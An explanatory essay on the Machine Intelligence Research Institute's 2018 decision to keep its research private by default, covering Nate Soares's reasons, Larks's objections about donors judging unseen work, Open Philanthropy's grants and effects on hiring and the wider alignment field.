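# MIRI's 2018 decision to keep its research private by default: the reasons, the objections and the outcome

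## What MIRI decided in 2018 and the reasons it gave

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its new research results private. MIRI works on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its leaders feared that some of its ideas might also advance capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. They also expected their researchers to work faster in private. Critics objected that donors could no longer judge the work. In December 2020 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the private research push had "largely failed", and MIRI (2024) repeated that verdict.

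Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it took its present name after a conference in 2012, shifted from public outreach to mathematics in 2013, and has been led by Soares since 2015. By 2018 its staff thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, was likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

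Most of MIRI's public research belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an agent should reason and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself. The best-known result is logical induction, from 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't guide someone who is unsure whether an unproved conjecture is true. Logical induction assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

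MIRI calls the purpose of such work deconfusion. Nate Soares's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) describes this as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity" is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. A student today can avoid this confusion because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on.

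### The private programme and the rule

In 2017 MIRI began a more engineering-heavy programme alongside agent foundations. Soares described its themes only in general terms:

- MIRI wanted new low-level foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and alignable from the start. They would be an alternative to gradient descent, the method of adjusting a neural network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors.
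- It hoped to find parts of cognition that people could inspect as cognition, without a return to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI.
- It was experimenting with alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computational environment.

The research needed programmers as well as unusual mathematicians, and MIRI planned to hire around ten new research staff in two years, most of them software engineers (MIRI 2017). Soares did not expect the new methods to compete with ordinary machine learning or to "sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon".

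MIRI began keeping research private with this programme, at first temporarily. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the staff committed to keeping the exploratory work non-public "at least through late 2017", to lower the risk of bringing AGI slightly closer and to spare researchers from weighing the safety of each new result. They planned to reconsider that autumn which projects could become public.

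By November 2018, MIRI had a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most of what its researchers found would stay inside the organisation "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Soares expected such decisions to be based usually on a specific safety benefit from the release. Academics normally publish unless there is a reason not to, but MIRI now required a reason to release a result, so it would keep the result private if nobody was sure.

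Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) treated the decision as a break with the habits of computer science and described MIRI as the first prominent organisation in the field to take such a step. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that the move was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

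The rule's scope is less clear than its wording suggests. Four days after the announcement, MIRI (2018) presented it as a policy for the new research directions, but MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) applies it to "our research overall". A good deal of research stayed public. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski published *Embedded Agency*, which recasts the whole agent foundations agenda as the single problem of characterising good reasoning for an agent inside its environment. Evan Hubinger, with Garrabrant and three others, published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on the danger that training produces a system with goals other than those it was trained towards. Hubinger joined the staff in 2019 on the understanding that his research would be public by default. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate who works on the theory of learning agents, also continued to publish.

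MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) directed readers to a comment by Soares on how the rule worked from day to day. Soares said that if everyone on a research programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without any procedure. The rule was meant to relieve researchers of pressure to decide too early. He also warned that people in machine learning, where the incentives favour publishing, would often judge a result "obviously safe" on too little evidence.

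Even so, MIRI (2019) told donors that most of its work was not public-facing. Garrabrant's forecasts give a rough idea of the change. He had predicted how much public progress there would be in five areas in 2018, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The published work matched his forecast in two areas and fell short in three. The largest shortfall was in the study of how agents model a world that contains them, where he had predicted 3 and later gave a score of 1. MIRI said that more of the year's research had stayed private than he had expected, and that the scores therefore did not reflect its overall progress. It made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

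### Soares's case

Soares set out to explain how he saw the decision, and his reasons are best read that way. He did not claim to have an argument that would persuade every rational person to do the same.

Soares thought most of MIRI's expected impact came from futures in which deconfusion succeeds and yields a principled account of optimisation that AI researchers can learn and use. He gave two analogies that lead to opposite answers on whether such an account would also make AI more powerful.

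Interval arithmetic calculates with bounds instead of single numbers. Given a number between 2 and 3, it returns a square root between 1.41 and 1.74. Working out how to do this takes careful thought about rounding errors, and the resulting method guarantees how large the error can be. It does not make the calculation faster, so inventing it carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which neural networks depend. Soares wrote that if insights about alignment are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

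Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still think in its terms, even though it does not by itself enable anyone to classify pictures of cats and a programmer can build a classifier while hardly thinking about it. A theory of alignable optimisation might play a similar role in later discoveries, in which case publishing it widely could do harm.

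MIRI could not tell beforehand which kind of insight it would have, because nobody can foresee what further ideas a given piece of deconfusion will lead to. Soares concluded that MIRI should be cautious and delay releasing results, possibly for a very long time. It could release a result later, to everyone or to a few groups it trusted, but could not take back one it had already released. He admitted that waiting also gives others less time to build on a result and may lead somebody to waste effort rediscovering it.

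The analogies show that the danger is possible, but not how common it is, and Soares did not estimate how many alignment insights would resemble probability theory. Probability theory was also about three centuries old before anyone used it to help build a learning machine, so it is a better example of unpredictability than of urgency.

Soares's next reason was that privacy would let researchers think more freely. MIRI's researchers knew that a deep idea about alignment might also help advance AI capabilities. Researchers who expected to publish had to ask early on whether each idea should be made public. This was tiring, and Soares reported that he and many of his colleagues shied away from such ideas instead. He thought they were avoiding a wide range of ideas, which might include most of the insights MIRI was looking for. Under the new rule, they could develop an idea and discuss it with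 colleagues, and consider its dangers only when somebody proposed to release it.

MIRI had tried keeping research private on a small scale, at retreats and in rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and the active support of all present. Researchers said afterwards that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. These reports are the only evidence Soares gave. He had no comparison with an open retreat and no measure of the ideas produced. The researchers were also MIRI's own staff, who presumably shared its view of the danger.

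The reports are also hard to interpret because a closed room removes both the worry about hazards and the audience, and either effect could account for what the researchers felt. Soares argued separately that having no audience helps. He observed that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they need not keep translating half-formed ideas into other people's language, and that founders of start-ups praise "stealth mode" for the same reason. The distinction affects how long research should stay private, since a few months would be enough to remove the audience, but addressing a fear that one's ideas may do harm in ten years' time would require much longer.

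Some readers at the time found the reasoning plausible. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, Ben Pace called the point about focus trivially correct and said the one about inhibition surprised him more. David Manheim replied that the point about inhibition rang true from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea. He wrote that separating what you think about from what you discuss has real drawbacks. MIRI's rule removed that separation between colleagues but increased it in conversations with outsiders.

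Soares also believed MIRI would reach the critical insights sooner if its researchers put research ahead of explaining it and felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide public. He was already working this way. He had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem (how an agent can justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does), and promised a paper on it soon, "or, at least, eventually".

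MIRI had seen this differently a year earlier. In a footnote to its 2017 strategy, it acknowledged that write-ups take time but said this drawback "will often be smaller than the benefits of the writing process" and of the resulting papers. Soares himself said that writing the logical induction paper had left its authors less confused. If that is typical, some of the time spent writing is research time, and MIRI saved less time by not writing than the 2018 argument implies.

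Soares's last main reason was that outsiders would not be missing much. He compared MIRI's results at the time, at best, to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams on electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. A practical scientist could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood the motivation for them. Soares preferred to wait until the ideas were distilled before sharing them, unless a project with the right commitments and a serious interest in deconfusion asked for them sooner.

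The comparison is awkward for a policy of secrecy. Soares himself says that Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. Under a policy like MIRI's, Maxwell could not have read Faraday's notebooks unless the two had worked at the same institute.

### The costs he conceded

Soares listed five ways in which the rule would make MIRI's work harder, and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, with fewer chances to try out collaborations.
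- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- Visitors, remote scholars and outside researchers would be able to give it less feedback.
- Prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support, so money would be harder to raise. (Larks, the pen name of a reviewer of AI safety organisations, was to press this one hardest.)
- Keeping secrets has social and logistical costs of its own.

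Soares planned to work hard to offset the damage to recruitment. He was not very worried about the loss to researchers elsewhere, because few of them seemed to benefit from MIRI's output, but he acknowledged that the loss was real for the handful who were also pursuing deconfusion. The remaining costs, he wrote, "will probably be paid in full". TurnTrout, a doctoral student who wrote on LessWrong and was among that handful, imagined spending a dissertation on insights that MIRI already had, but still thought the policy might be right.

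They were the reason MIRI had not adopted the rule years earlier. MIRI had once needed to persuade people that the problem existed, but by 2018 Soares judged that most of the world's research effort motivated by AGI safety was already going into influence and field-building, so MIRI would do better to work on the problem directly. MIRI also had more money. Its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $3.75 million in 2018, and it had enough reserves to last about a year and a half. To recruit, it ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018, where it could meet in person candidates who would never see its current research on paper.

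### How much depends on the hazard

MIRI's presumption of secrecy, which may last for years, rests mostly on the risk that its discoveries could help advance AI capabilities. Without that risk, the time needed to write papers and the rawness of the ideas would still be good reasons not to write papers, but poor reasons to withhold notes. Donald Hobson, another commenter on LessWrong, suggested that MIRI put rough scraps online once it understood an area well enough to be confident they were safe, since young people hoping to work there in five years would read them anyway. This would take very little time. Having an audience could still distract researchers, but Soares did not consider the gain in attention from avoiding this a major consideration on its own.

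Alternatively, the argument rests on researchers' belief in the hazard, because a researcher who wrongly thinks an idea is dangerous will still shy away from it. Soares accepted this, writing that it had helped to put off examining the fears even when they turned out to be "paranoid or silly". But if the fears really were silly, MIRI could also have tried to talk its researchers out of them without giving up any openness.

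Soares's reasons also imply that a result can be too raw to be useful to anybody and still too dangerous to publish. This can look inconsistent, but the danger may come later than the publication. Soares thought that researchers could hardly predict what an insight would lead to over the next decade. Logical induction, for example, can be useless to an engineer in 2018 and still lead to something an engineer wants in 2028.

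This removes the contradiction but weakens the argument that outsiders lose little. If other people can develop a raw idea into a capabilities advance within ten years, they can also develop it into an alignment advance in that time, and secrecy prevents both. Anyone who prefers secrecy has to think the harmful outcome is more likely or matters more. There is a case for thinking so, because far more people work on making AI powerful than on the questions MIRI cared about. Soares came close to making this case when he complained that most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" for being excited by logical induction, but he did not spell it out. The case would also weaken with every outside researcher who took up those questions.

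The hazard is also smaller if AGI is near. Soares granted that if deep learning was already very close to AGI, MIRI's ideas would hardly have time to influence capabilities, and most of their value would come from applying them directly to deep-learning systems. He declined to rely on this because his colleagues disagreed about how long remained, and he did not want a course of action that was "safe only in worlds where timelines are short". The 2017 strategy supports his account of the disagreement. MIRI's researchers had just moved towards earlier dates, but their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035.

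MIRI was therefore most concerned about the danger of publishing if AGI was decades away, and about the need for speed if it was close. If AGI was close, secrecy would protect against very little, and the useful results would be ones that builders of deep-learning systems could apply, which they could do only if MIRI shared them. The policy allowed MIRI to release results when it expected a safety benefit, but left that judgment to MIRI alone.

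## Whether donors can judge research they cannot read

Because MIRI alone decided what to release, donors had little besides its word by which to judge the private research. Soares had conceded that this would make money harder to raise, and Larks raised the same point as an objection. His yearly reviews weighed each AI safety organisation's published work against its budget, and he compared his role to a securities analyst's. Donors used the reviews. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), published on the popular blog Slate Star Codex, referred readers interested in AI safety to Larks and told those in a hurry to search for his conclusions.

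Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI in its early years, had friends on the staff, and had donated to it for many years.

### Larks's dilemma

A month after the announcement, Larks wrote that he found the policy "very awkward to deal with", though he had a good deal of sympathy for it. He did not want donors to push researchers into publishing hazardous ideas too early. Like Soares, he thought that researchers might avoid risky topics if they were expected to publish, much as people in business no longer put sensitive matters in emails. He also reasoned that if saving the world requires secret research, somebody has to do it, and he was not sure that anybody was much better placed than MIRI.

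He worried that if donors pay people who say "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret", charlatans will learn to say it. If donors refuse to pay, they give researchers a financial reason to reveal possible hazards. Both problems also apply to groups other than MIRI. Even a donor who somehow knew that MIRI was honest would, by funding it on trust, show less honest groups that they could raise money by making the same claim.

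Larks listed some other reasons why an organisation might publish nothing. It might have "failed to produce anything publishable". Its staff might enjoy fooling themselves that they had exciting secrets. Or they might be doing something wrong and not want to be caught. Self-deception is the hardest of these for a donor to detect, because the staff would vouch for the work sincerely.

He also knew that MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as he knew, MIRI had never released it, and he wondered whether everyone had forgotten about it. Soares had described the new policy as a delay, but a donor can't easily tell an eight-year delay with no review date from permanent secrecy.

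Larks considered some solutions and was not satisfied with any of them. One was for donors to trust secret research if the people doing it were impeccably moral and followed a code that donors understood, but he did not think this was true of MIRI or of many other organisations. Those conditions would also protect donors only against dishonesty, since scrupulous people can spend years on a bad idea.

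Alternatively, major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller donors, or MIRI could decide that it no longer needed smaller donors. Larks wrote that if MIRI was already doing this, it was keeping that secret from him. Small donors who relied on a major donor's word would have to trust that donor's competence and independence, and someone who has already given millions has a motive to think well of the work.

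He also asked whether employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping the hazardous ideas to themselves. Such leaks could expose misconduct, but not the flaws in research that employees wrongly believed in.

Larks thought that, in general, a new charity should get its money from people who know it well, as a start-up does, and appeal to less expert donors once it has a record that strangers can check. MIRI had such a record by 2018 but was about to stop adding much to it. On Larks's model, it should have gone back to depending on people who knew its work closely.

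In 2018 he wrote that he could not "in good faith" give to MIRI that year because of its lack of disclosure. He added that it already had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation he reviewed, except perhaps the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He planned to give instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

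In 2019 he made the same decision in almost the same words. He granted that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent and probably believed their work was important, but observed that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless projects. He again chose CHAI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and added Ought, a research group in San Francisco, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects. Although he had said a year earlier that he preferred to evaluate recipients himself, he was willing to rely on an intermediary, at least one that published write-ups of its grants.

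His 2020 review was more positive about MIRI's people, its track record and the little research it released. He still could not endorse funding a large organisation "without tangible evidence for many years", and he planned to support CHAI and the Long-Term Future Fund again. He learned that MIRI was changing direction after he had published the review.

### How much silence tells a donor

How far silence should lower a donor's opinion of a research programme depends on how often a good programme would be silent anyway. An example with invented numbers makes this clearer. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that a programme is productive. If the programme normally publishes, suppose that a productive one has a 0.1 chance of publishing nothing in a year, and an unproductive one a 0.6 chance. Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability after a piece of evidence, puts the estimate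 after a silent year at

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.03 / 0.45, or about 7%.

If the programme is secret, a productive one might publish nothing with probability 0.95 and an unproductive one with probability 1. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.285 / 0.985, or about 29%, that a programme that publishes nothing is productive.

| Invented example | Normal publishing | Secrecy |
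|---|---|---|
| Chance of a silent year if productive | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a silent year if unproductive | 0.6 | 1 |
| Donor's estimate after a silent year | 7% | 29% |
| Chance that the programme publishes something | 55% | 1.5% |
| Donor's estimate after a publication | 49% | 100% |

When a programme keeps its research secret, a lack of publications gives a donor little reason to drop it, but the donor will almost certainly see nothing else. Suppose the donor funds any programme with at least a 20% chance of being productive. If programmes publish normally, after one year the donor stops funding 60% of the unproductive ones and wrongly stops funding 10% of the productive ones. If they keep their research secret, the donor continues to fund them all.

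The result depends heavily on the 0.95 chance of a silent year, which assumes that a productive secret programme almost never finds anything it can safely release. MIRI's rule did allow some releases. If the chance were 0.7 instead, and the years were independent, three silent years would reduce the donor's estimate to 13%, rather than 27%. Larks's complaint about many years without evidence is therefore much stronger if MIRI should have had something safe to show by then.

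The example also assumes that the donor learns nothing from the decision to go private. If unproductive programmes were twice as likely as productive ones to choose secrecy, that choice alone would lower the estimate from 30% to about 18%. Larks's charlatans would make secrecy more common among unproductive programmes. The adjustment should be small for MIRI, because it began keeping research private only a year after logical induction and gave reasons that did not depend on how the work was going.

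### Replies to Larks

Several people replied to Larks in the comments on his 2019 review, including a researcher with MIRI funding who published most of their own work. The researcher agreed that donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output alone, but denied that a non-disclosure policy should disqualify it. They suggested treating private research like management overhead, which brings donors no direct benefit but may still be worth paying for.

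This rule is workable, but it does not favour MIRI. A donor who follows it should support MIRI only if the public research alone justifies the whole budget. Larks put MIRI's 2019 spending at $6 million and CHAI's at $2 million, and MIRI said that most of its work was not public-facing. Larks admired some of what MIRI published and called *Risks from Learned Optimization* an excellent paper. In 2020 he cited a count by Riedel and Deibel that ranked MIRI third for citations in technical AI safety between 2016 and 2020, but nearly three of those years came before MIRI announced its privacy policy for research.

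Another commenter had mixed feelings about the secrecy but did not worry that MIRI would abuse it. The commenter expected MIRI's researchers to carry on much as before, with more focus, and was amused that Larks feared in successive paragraphs that MIRI had no good research and that it was hiding its best research. Larks could reasonably hold both fears, since he did not know whether donors were wasting money on poor research or the field was missing out on good research.

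Larks gave little weight to MIRI's admission that its progress in 2019 was slower than expected, because he thought organisations' self-reports mostly reflect how keen they are to sell themselves. The same commenter replied that a cheerful report would have been more worrying, and that a somewhat negative one did not look like an attempt to mislead.

The admission is decent evidence against deliberate deception, because an organisation asking for money has a strong incentive to hide bad news, but it is weaker evidence against self-deception. MIRI (2020) recalled that in December 2019 it had reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results, and within a year its leaders stopped focusing on the main private project. Donors who believed the 2019 report had some warning, though "steady progress" gave them little reason to expect the change so soon. The commenter had worried about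 something like this, and wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results, such as Soares's promised work on tiling agents.

People also disagreed about how much scrutiny donors had lost. One commenter thought outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work more when it was open. By this account, most of academia and industry had ignored it, and the few alignment researchers who engaged, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, had mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. Someone else pointed out an important exception. Open Philanthropy had asked people to evaluate the work and then made a substantial donation because of the logical induction paper.

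### How Open Philanthropy decided

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research. It explained the grant at length because it and others had found MIRI's work "challenging to assess". MIRI was still publishing normally at the time.

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, set out his own view of the part of agent foundations that aims at a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research, but ended up relying on a simple argument that people who don't understand what they are building will probably make mistakes, and that with advanced AI even a small mistake could be catastrophic.

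Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed five of the papers, mostly without enthusiasm. Dewey thought that if the research reached maturity and there was little other alignment research, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising.

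Even when he could read the papers, Dewey relied partly on trust. He wrote that he considered MIRI's researchers thoughtful and dedicated, and that their optimism significantly raised the lowest probability he was willing to assign. He also knew that experts' lack of interest in a result could be misleading. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory, although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

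In October 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. It did so largely because a machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of the logical induction work, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited by MIRI's technical research. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, because it had since funded several other groups.

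A single public result, read by one capable reviewer, had therefore helped bring MIRI several million dollars. MIRI could have shown the same result to the same reviewer in confidence. Other donors would then have been unable to read the paper and judge it themselves, but they would have lost little else, since Open Philanthropy never named the reviewer.

Open Philanthropy continued its grants to MIRI under the new policy. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records $2,652,500 over two years, including an addition in November 2019. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as it had before. It did not mention anyone reading MIRI's private results. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for a much larger 2020 grant of $7,703,750. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open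 Philanthropy's grants, dates the 2020 award to February and lists the amount as $6,243,750 in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*.

These grants show that a well-informed donor was willing to fund research that the public could not see, but they are poor evidence that the research was good. If the committee did not read the research, it based its confidence on MIRI's people and on work that MIRI had published before 2018, and it could not tell from either how the private programme was going.

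### What happened to MIRI's income

MIRI needed small donors as well as Open Philanthropy, its largest funder. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reported that Open Philanthropy might give more, but only if other sources provided at least half of MIRI's total support. Larks disliked this practice in general, because it made charities spend effort on marketing and other donors spend effort on research. Once MIRI kept its work private, those donors had very little to read when doing that research.

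MIRI's 2018 fundraiser opened four days after the announcement. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million (MIRI 2018). MIRI had already raised about $4.3 million that year, so its total of roughly $5.2 million still exceeded the $4.8 million it expected to spend in 2019 (MIRI 2018).

The year before is a poor benchmark because MIRI received far more than it expected in 2017, and the *Timeline of AI safety* connects a number of that year's donations to people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency. The 2016 fundraiser, which came before both the cryptocurrency boom and the secrecy, raised $589,248 from 251 donors and missed its target of $750,000. Compared with 2016, 2018 was a good year, although the two campaigns ran at different times and donors in 2018 could have their gifts matched from a pool of up to $200,000.

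MIRI's spending kept rising, from $3.75 million in 2018 to about $6 million in 2019 and $7.5 million in 2020, according to Larks. The 2020 increase was partly due to the costs of moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI's reserves also grew, from $9.35 million at the end of 2019 to $13.38 million a year later. Larks had warned that large reserves can free a charity from the need to convince donors.

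Its income, however, came from fewer sources. MIRI listed $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy's share was therefore more than two-thirds, well above the half it had aimed for in 2017. If Open Philanthropy paid its 2017 grant in equal instalments, other donors gave MIRI about $4 million in 2018 and half as much in 2020. Secrecy may have contributed to that fall, but so may the end of the cryptocurrency boom, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser in 2020. MIRI had come to rely mainly on large donors, as Larks had suggested it might, but there was no public assurance that those donors had read its research.

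### A reader with access

If MIRI had let an independent reviewer read the private results and publish a verdict that left out the hazardous details, donors would have learned whether there was any substantial work and whether a competent outsider thought it was making progress. That would have partly answered Larks's suspicions, including the one about self-deception, which no assurance from MIRI's own staff could settle.

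Outsiders still learned something they could not have found out themselves. METR said publicly that an earlier risk report by Anthropic had understated the acceleration, so access did not stop it from criticising the company. But readers have to trust METR about most of the underlying evidence. METR also had an easier question to answer than a trusted reader at MIRI would have had, because it was estimating how fast models were improving at tasks with clear measures of success. The MIRI reader would have had to judge whether unfinished ideas about optimisation might one day make AI safer, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had been unable to agree on the value of even MIRI's finished papers.

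## Whether secrecy harmed recruitment, outside criticism and the wider field

Larks also objected that MIRI risked "impoverishing the field" by hiding its best work, because alignment would look unproductive to people who might otherwise join it.

The objection rests on a model of field growth that he set out in 2018. Researchers identify interesting problems, and some of the people who read about them can't resist working on them. Solving some of the problems gives the field prestige, which attracts more people, and the cycle repeats. On this model, secrecy does harm at both stages, because outsiders don't read about the problems or learn that some have been solved.

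In the same review, Larks also complained that the field's growing respectability had brought in a lot of weak work, including many papers that he summarised as "just use ML to learn ethics". He feared that enough of it would put off strong researchers. Larks did not connect this complaint to the danger from secrecy, but it makes that danger look worse. If MIRI's private work was better than the average published paper, withholding it lowered the standard of what a newcomer could read.

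Soares's answer was that plenty of other people were already working on field-building. That doesn't quite address this point, because in Larks's model the published research is itself the outreach. Other groups could explain why alignment matters, but only MIRI could publish its own problems and solutions.

A better reply came from a commenter on Larks's 2019 review, who recalled that MIRI had once written a set of formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field formed around them, and that hardly anyone read them or built on them. The commenter had found MIRI's papers confusing for years and first understood the research programme from *Embedded Agency*, which MIRI published the same autumn it announced the policy. Larks also found *Embedded Agency* very intuitive, and said that little in it was new to people who had worked through MIRI's less accessible writing. So publishing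 more papers would not necessarily have drawn more people in. Under the policy, MIRI could still explain its older problems well, but outsiders could not see the problems of the newer programme, for which it most wanted to hire.

Some people doubted that growth was the right aim. In the discussion of *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a commenter named Linda argued that the field should care about deep work, and that the main obstacle to it for academics is the pressure to publish constantly. MIRI had freed its researchers from that pressure, but the field still needed people to do the deep work, and MIRI was trying hard to find them.

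### What happened to hiring

In 2017, MIRI set a target of adding ten research staff by the end of 2019. It expected engineers to be much easier to find than the mathematicians it had hired before. By its 2018 progress review, it had added three people. It thought six to eight by the deadline was most likely and still considered nine or ten possible.

In a public question-and-answer session, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), Buck Shlegeris said he split his time about equally between recruitment and technical work, which was mostly private. He interviewed most of the candidates for engineering jobs. A year earlier he had said that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could and would probably hire about ten over the next year. A questioner could find only two new hires. Shlegeris replied that MIRI had hired about five, some of them not yet announced,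 so he had been wrong by a factor of two.

If his five include the two the questioner knew about, MIRI had added about seven research staff since setting its target, counting one earlier engineer and Evan Hubinger. That was within its revised forecast but three short of its original goal.

Shlegeris did not blame secrecy for MIRI's difficulty in hiring engineers. He had come to think MIRI needed better engineers than he first supposed, because the work was abstract and small differences in skill made large differences in output. The engineers used difficult tools, including the programming language Haskell, and had to make many decisions themselves because MIRI had little management. MIRI also liked to get to know people through internships or trials before offering them permanent jobs, which slowed hiring.

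Secrecy may have contributed to the recruitment shortfall. Engineers who direct their own work need to understand the whole programme, and candidates could not read about it. MIRI also had less opportunity to assess candidates by seeing how they tackled its current problems in public. Soares had expected this when he listed the rule's drawbacks. But high hiring standards alone would explain the shortfall, and Shlegeris did not say how many people the secrecy had put off.

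Hubinger's exemption from MIRI's private-by-default rule shows that the rule could be an obstacle and that MIRI was willing to relax it. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he explained that he strongly believed in collaborating with other safety researchers and the machine-learning community, and therefore in sharing research. A researcher without an established public agenda was in a weaker position to ask for an exemption.

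MIRI's main substitute for published problems was the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques. MIRI paid all the participants' expenses for four days of classes and discussions on AI risk, rationality and the work of several safety groups. Shlegeris thought the name slightly misleading, because the workshops also took technical people from other fields.

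Of the people who attended the workshops in 2018, one joined MIRI full-time, four became interns and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to different safety organisations. Larks, who had not attended a workshop, thought they were very valuable because the field had too few ways for technically talented people to enter it. The workshops could also reach people who would never have read a MIRI paper. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to the logician Arthur Milchior's review of a workshop he had attended and of MIRI's application process. Milchior's recruiter explained that he knew less about AI safety than many candidates, but was a very good programmer and had seemed worth the effort to invite.

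However, a workshop reaches fewer people than a paper. MIRI had to find each participant and pay for the trip, whereas a published problem can attract a student nobody at MIRI has heard of.

Applications to MIRI's summer fellowship, which it also ran with CFAR, rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018. The fellowship took place before the November announcement, so this rise can't show that secrecy did no harm. The rise may even support Larks, since the 2018 programme was more mathematical than the 2017 one and ended with participants publishing a burst of their own analyses. Almost all of the 2018 workshop results also date from before the announcement.

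The evidence from later applicants is thin and mostly concerns problems other than secrecy. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next*, a post from June 2022, is by someone who applied to be a software engineer in February 2020 and hoped to become a researcher. MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring, but never did. *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, an earlier post apparently by the same person, describes completing eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to impress Shlegeris. Two months later, Shlegeris told the applicant that MIRI had stopped hiring. The applicant tried again after Shlegeris had left MIRI, and received an automated reply in his name with a link to the same introductory test.

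This is poor administration during a pandemic, and secrecy does not explain it. The applicant wanted to work at MIRI despite the policy and was willing to do weeks of exercises. We can infer little from one such person about how many others never applied.

### Whether outsiders could still correct MIRI's mistakes

Larks's 2019 review also gives an example of how isolation can harm research. It comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Yudkowsky and Soares had proposed a new version, functional decision theory, in a public paper in 2017.

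Newcomb's problem shows how functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory, a standard academic view. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best outcome. That means taking both boxes, since your choice can't change what is already in them, but people who do so nearly always find the closed box empty. Functional decision theory treats your choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also worked through. It recommends taking only the closed box, because if the procedure produces that choice, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it and filled the box.

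Two academic philosophers published criticisms of the theory. Larks thought the criticisms were mostly mistaken, which he counted in MIRI's favour. But he also thought the philosophers had argued convincingly that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were attacking, and that secrecy had probably worsened MIRI's isolation from academia.

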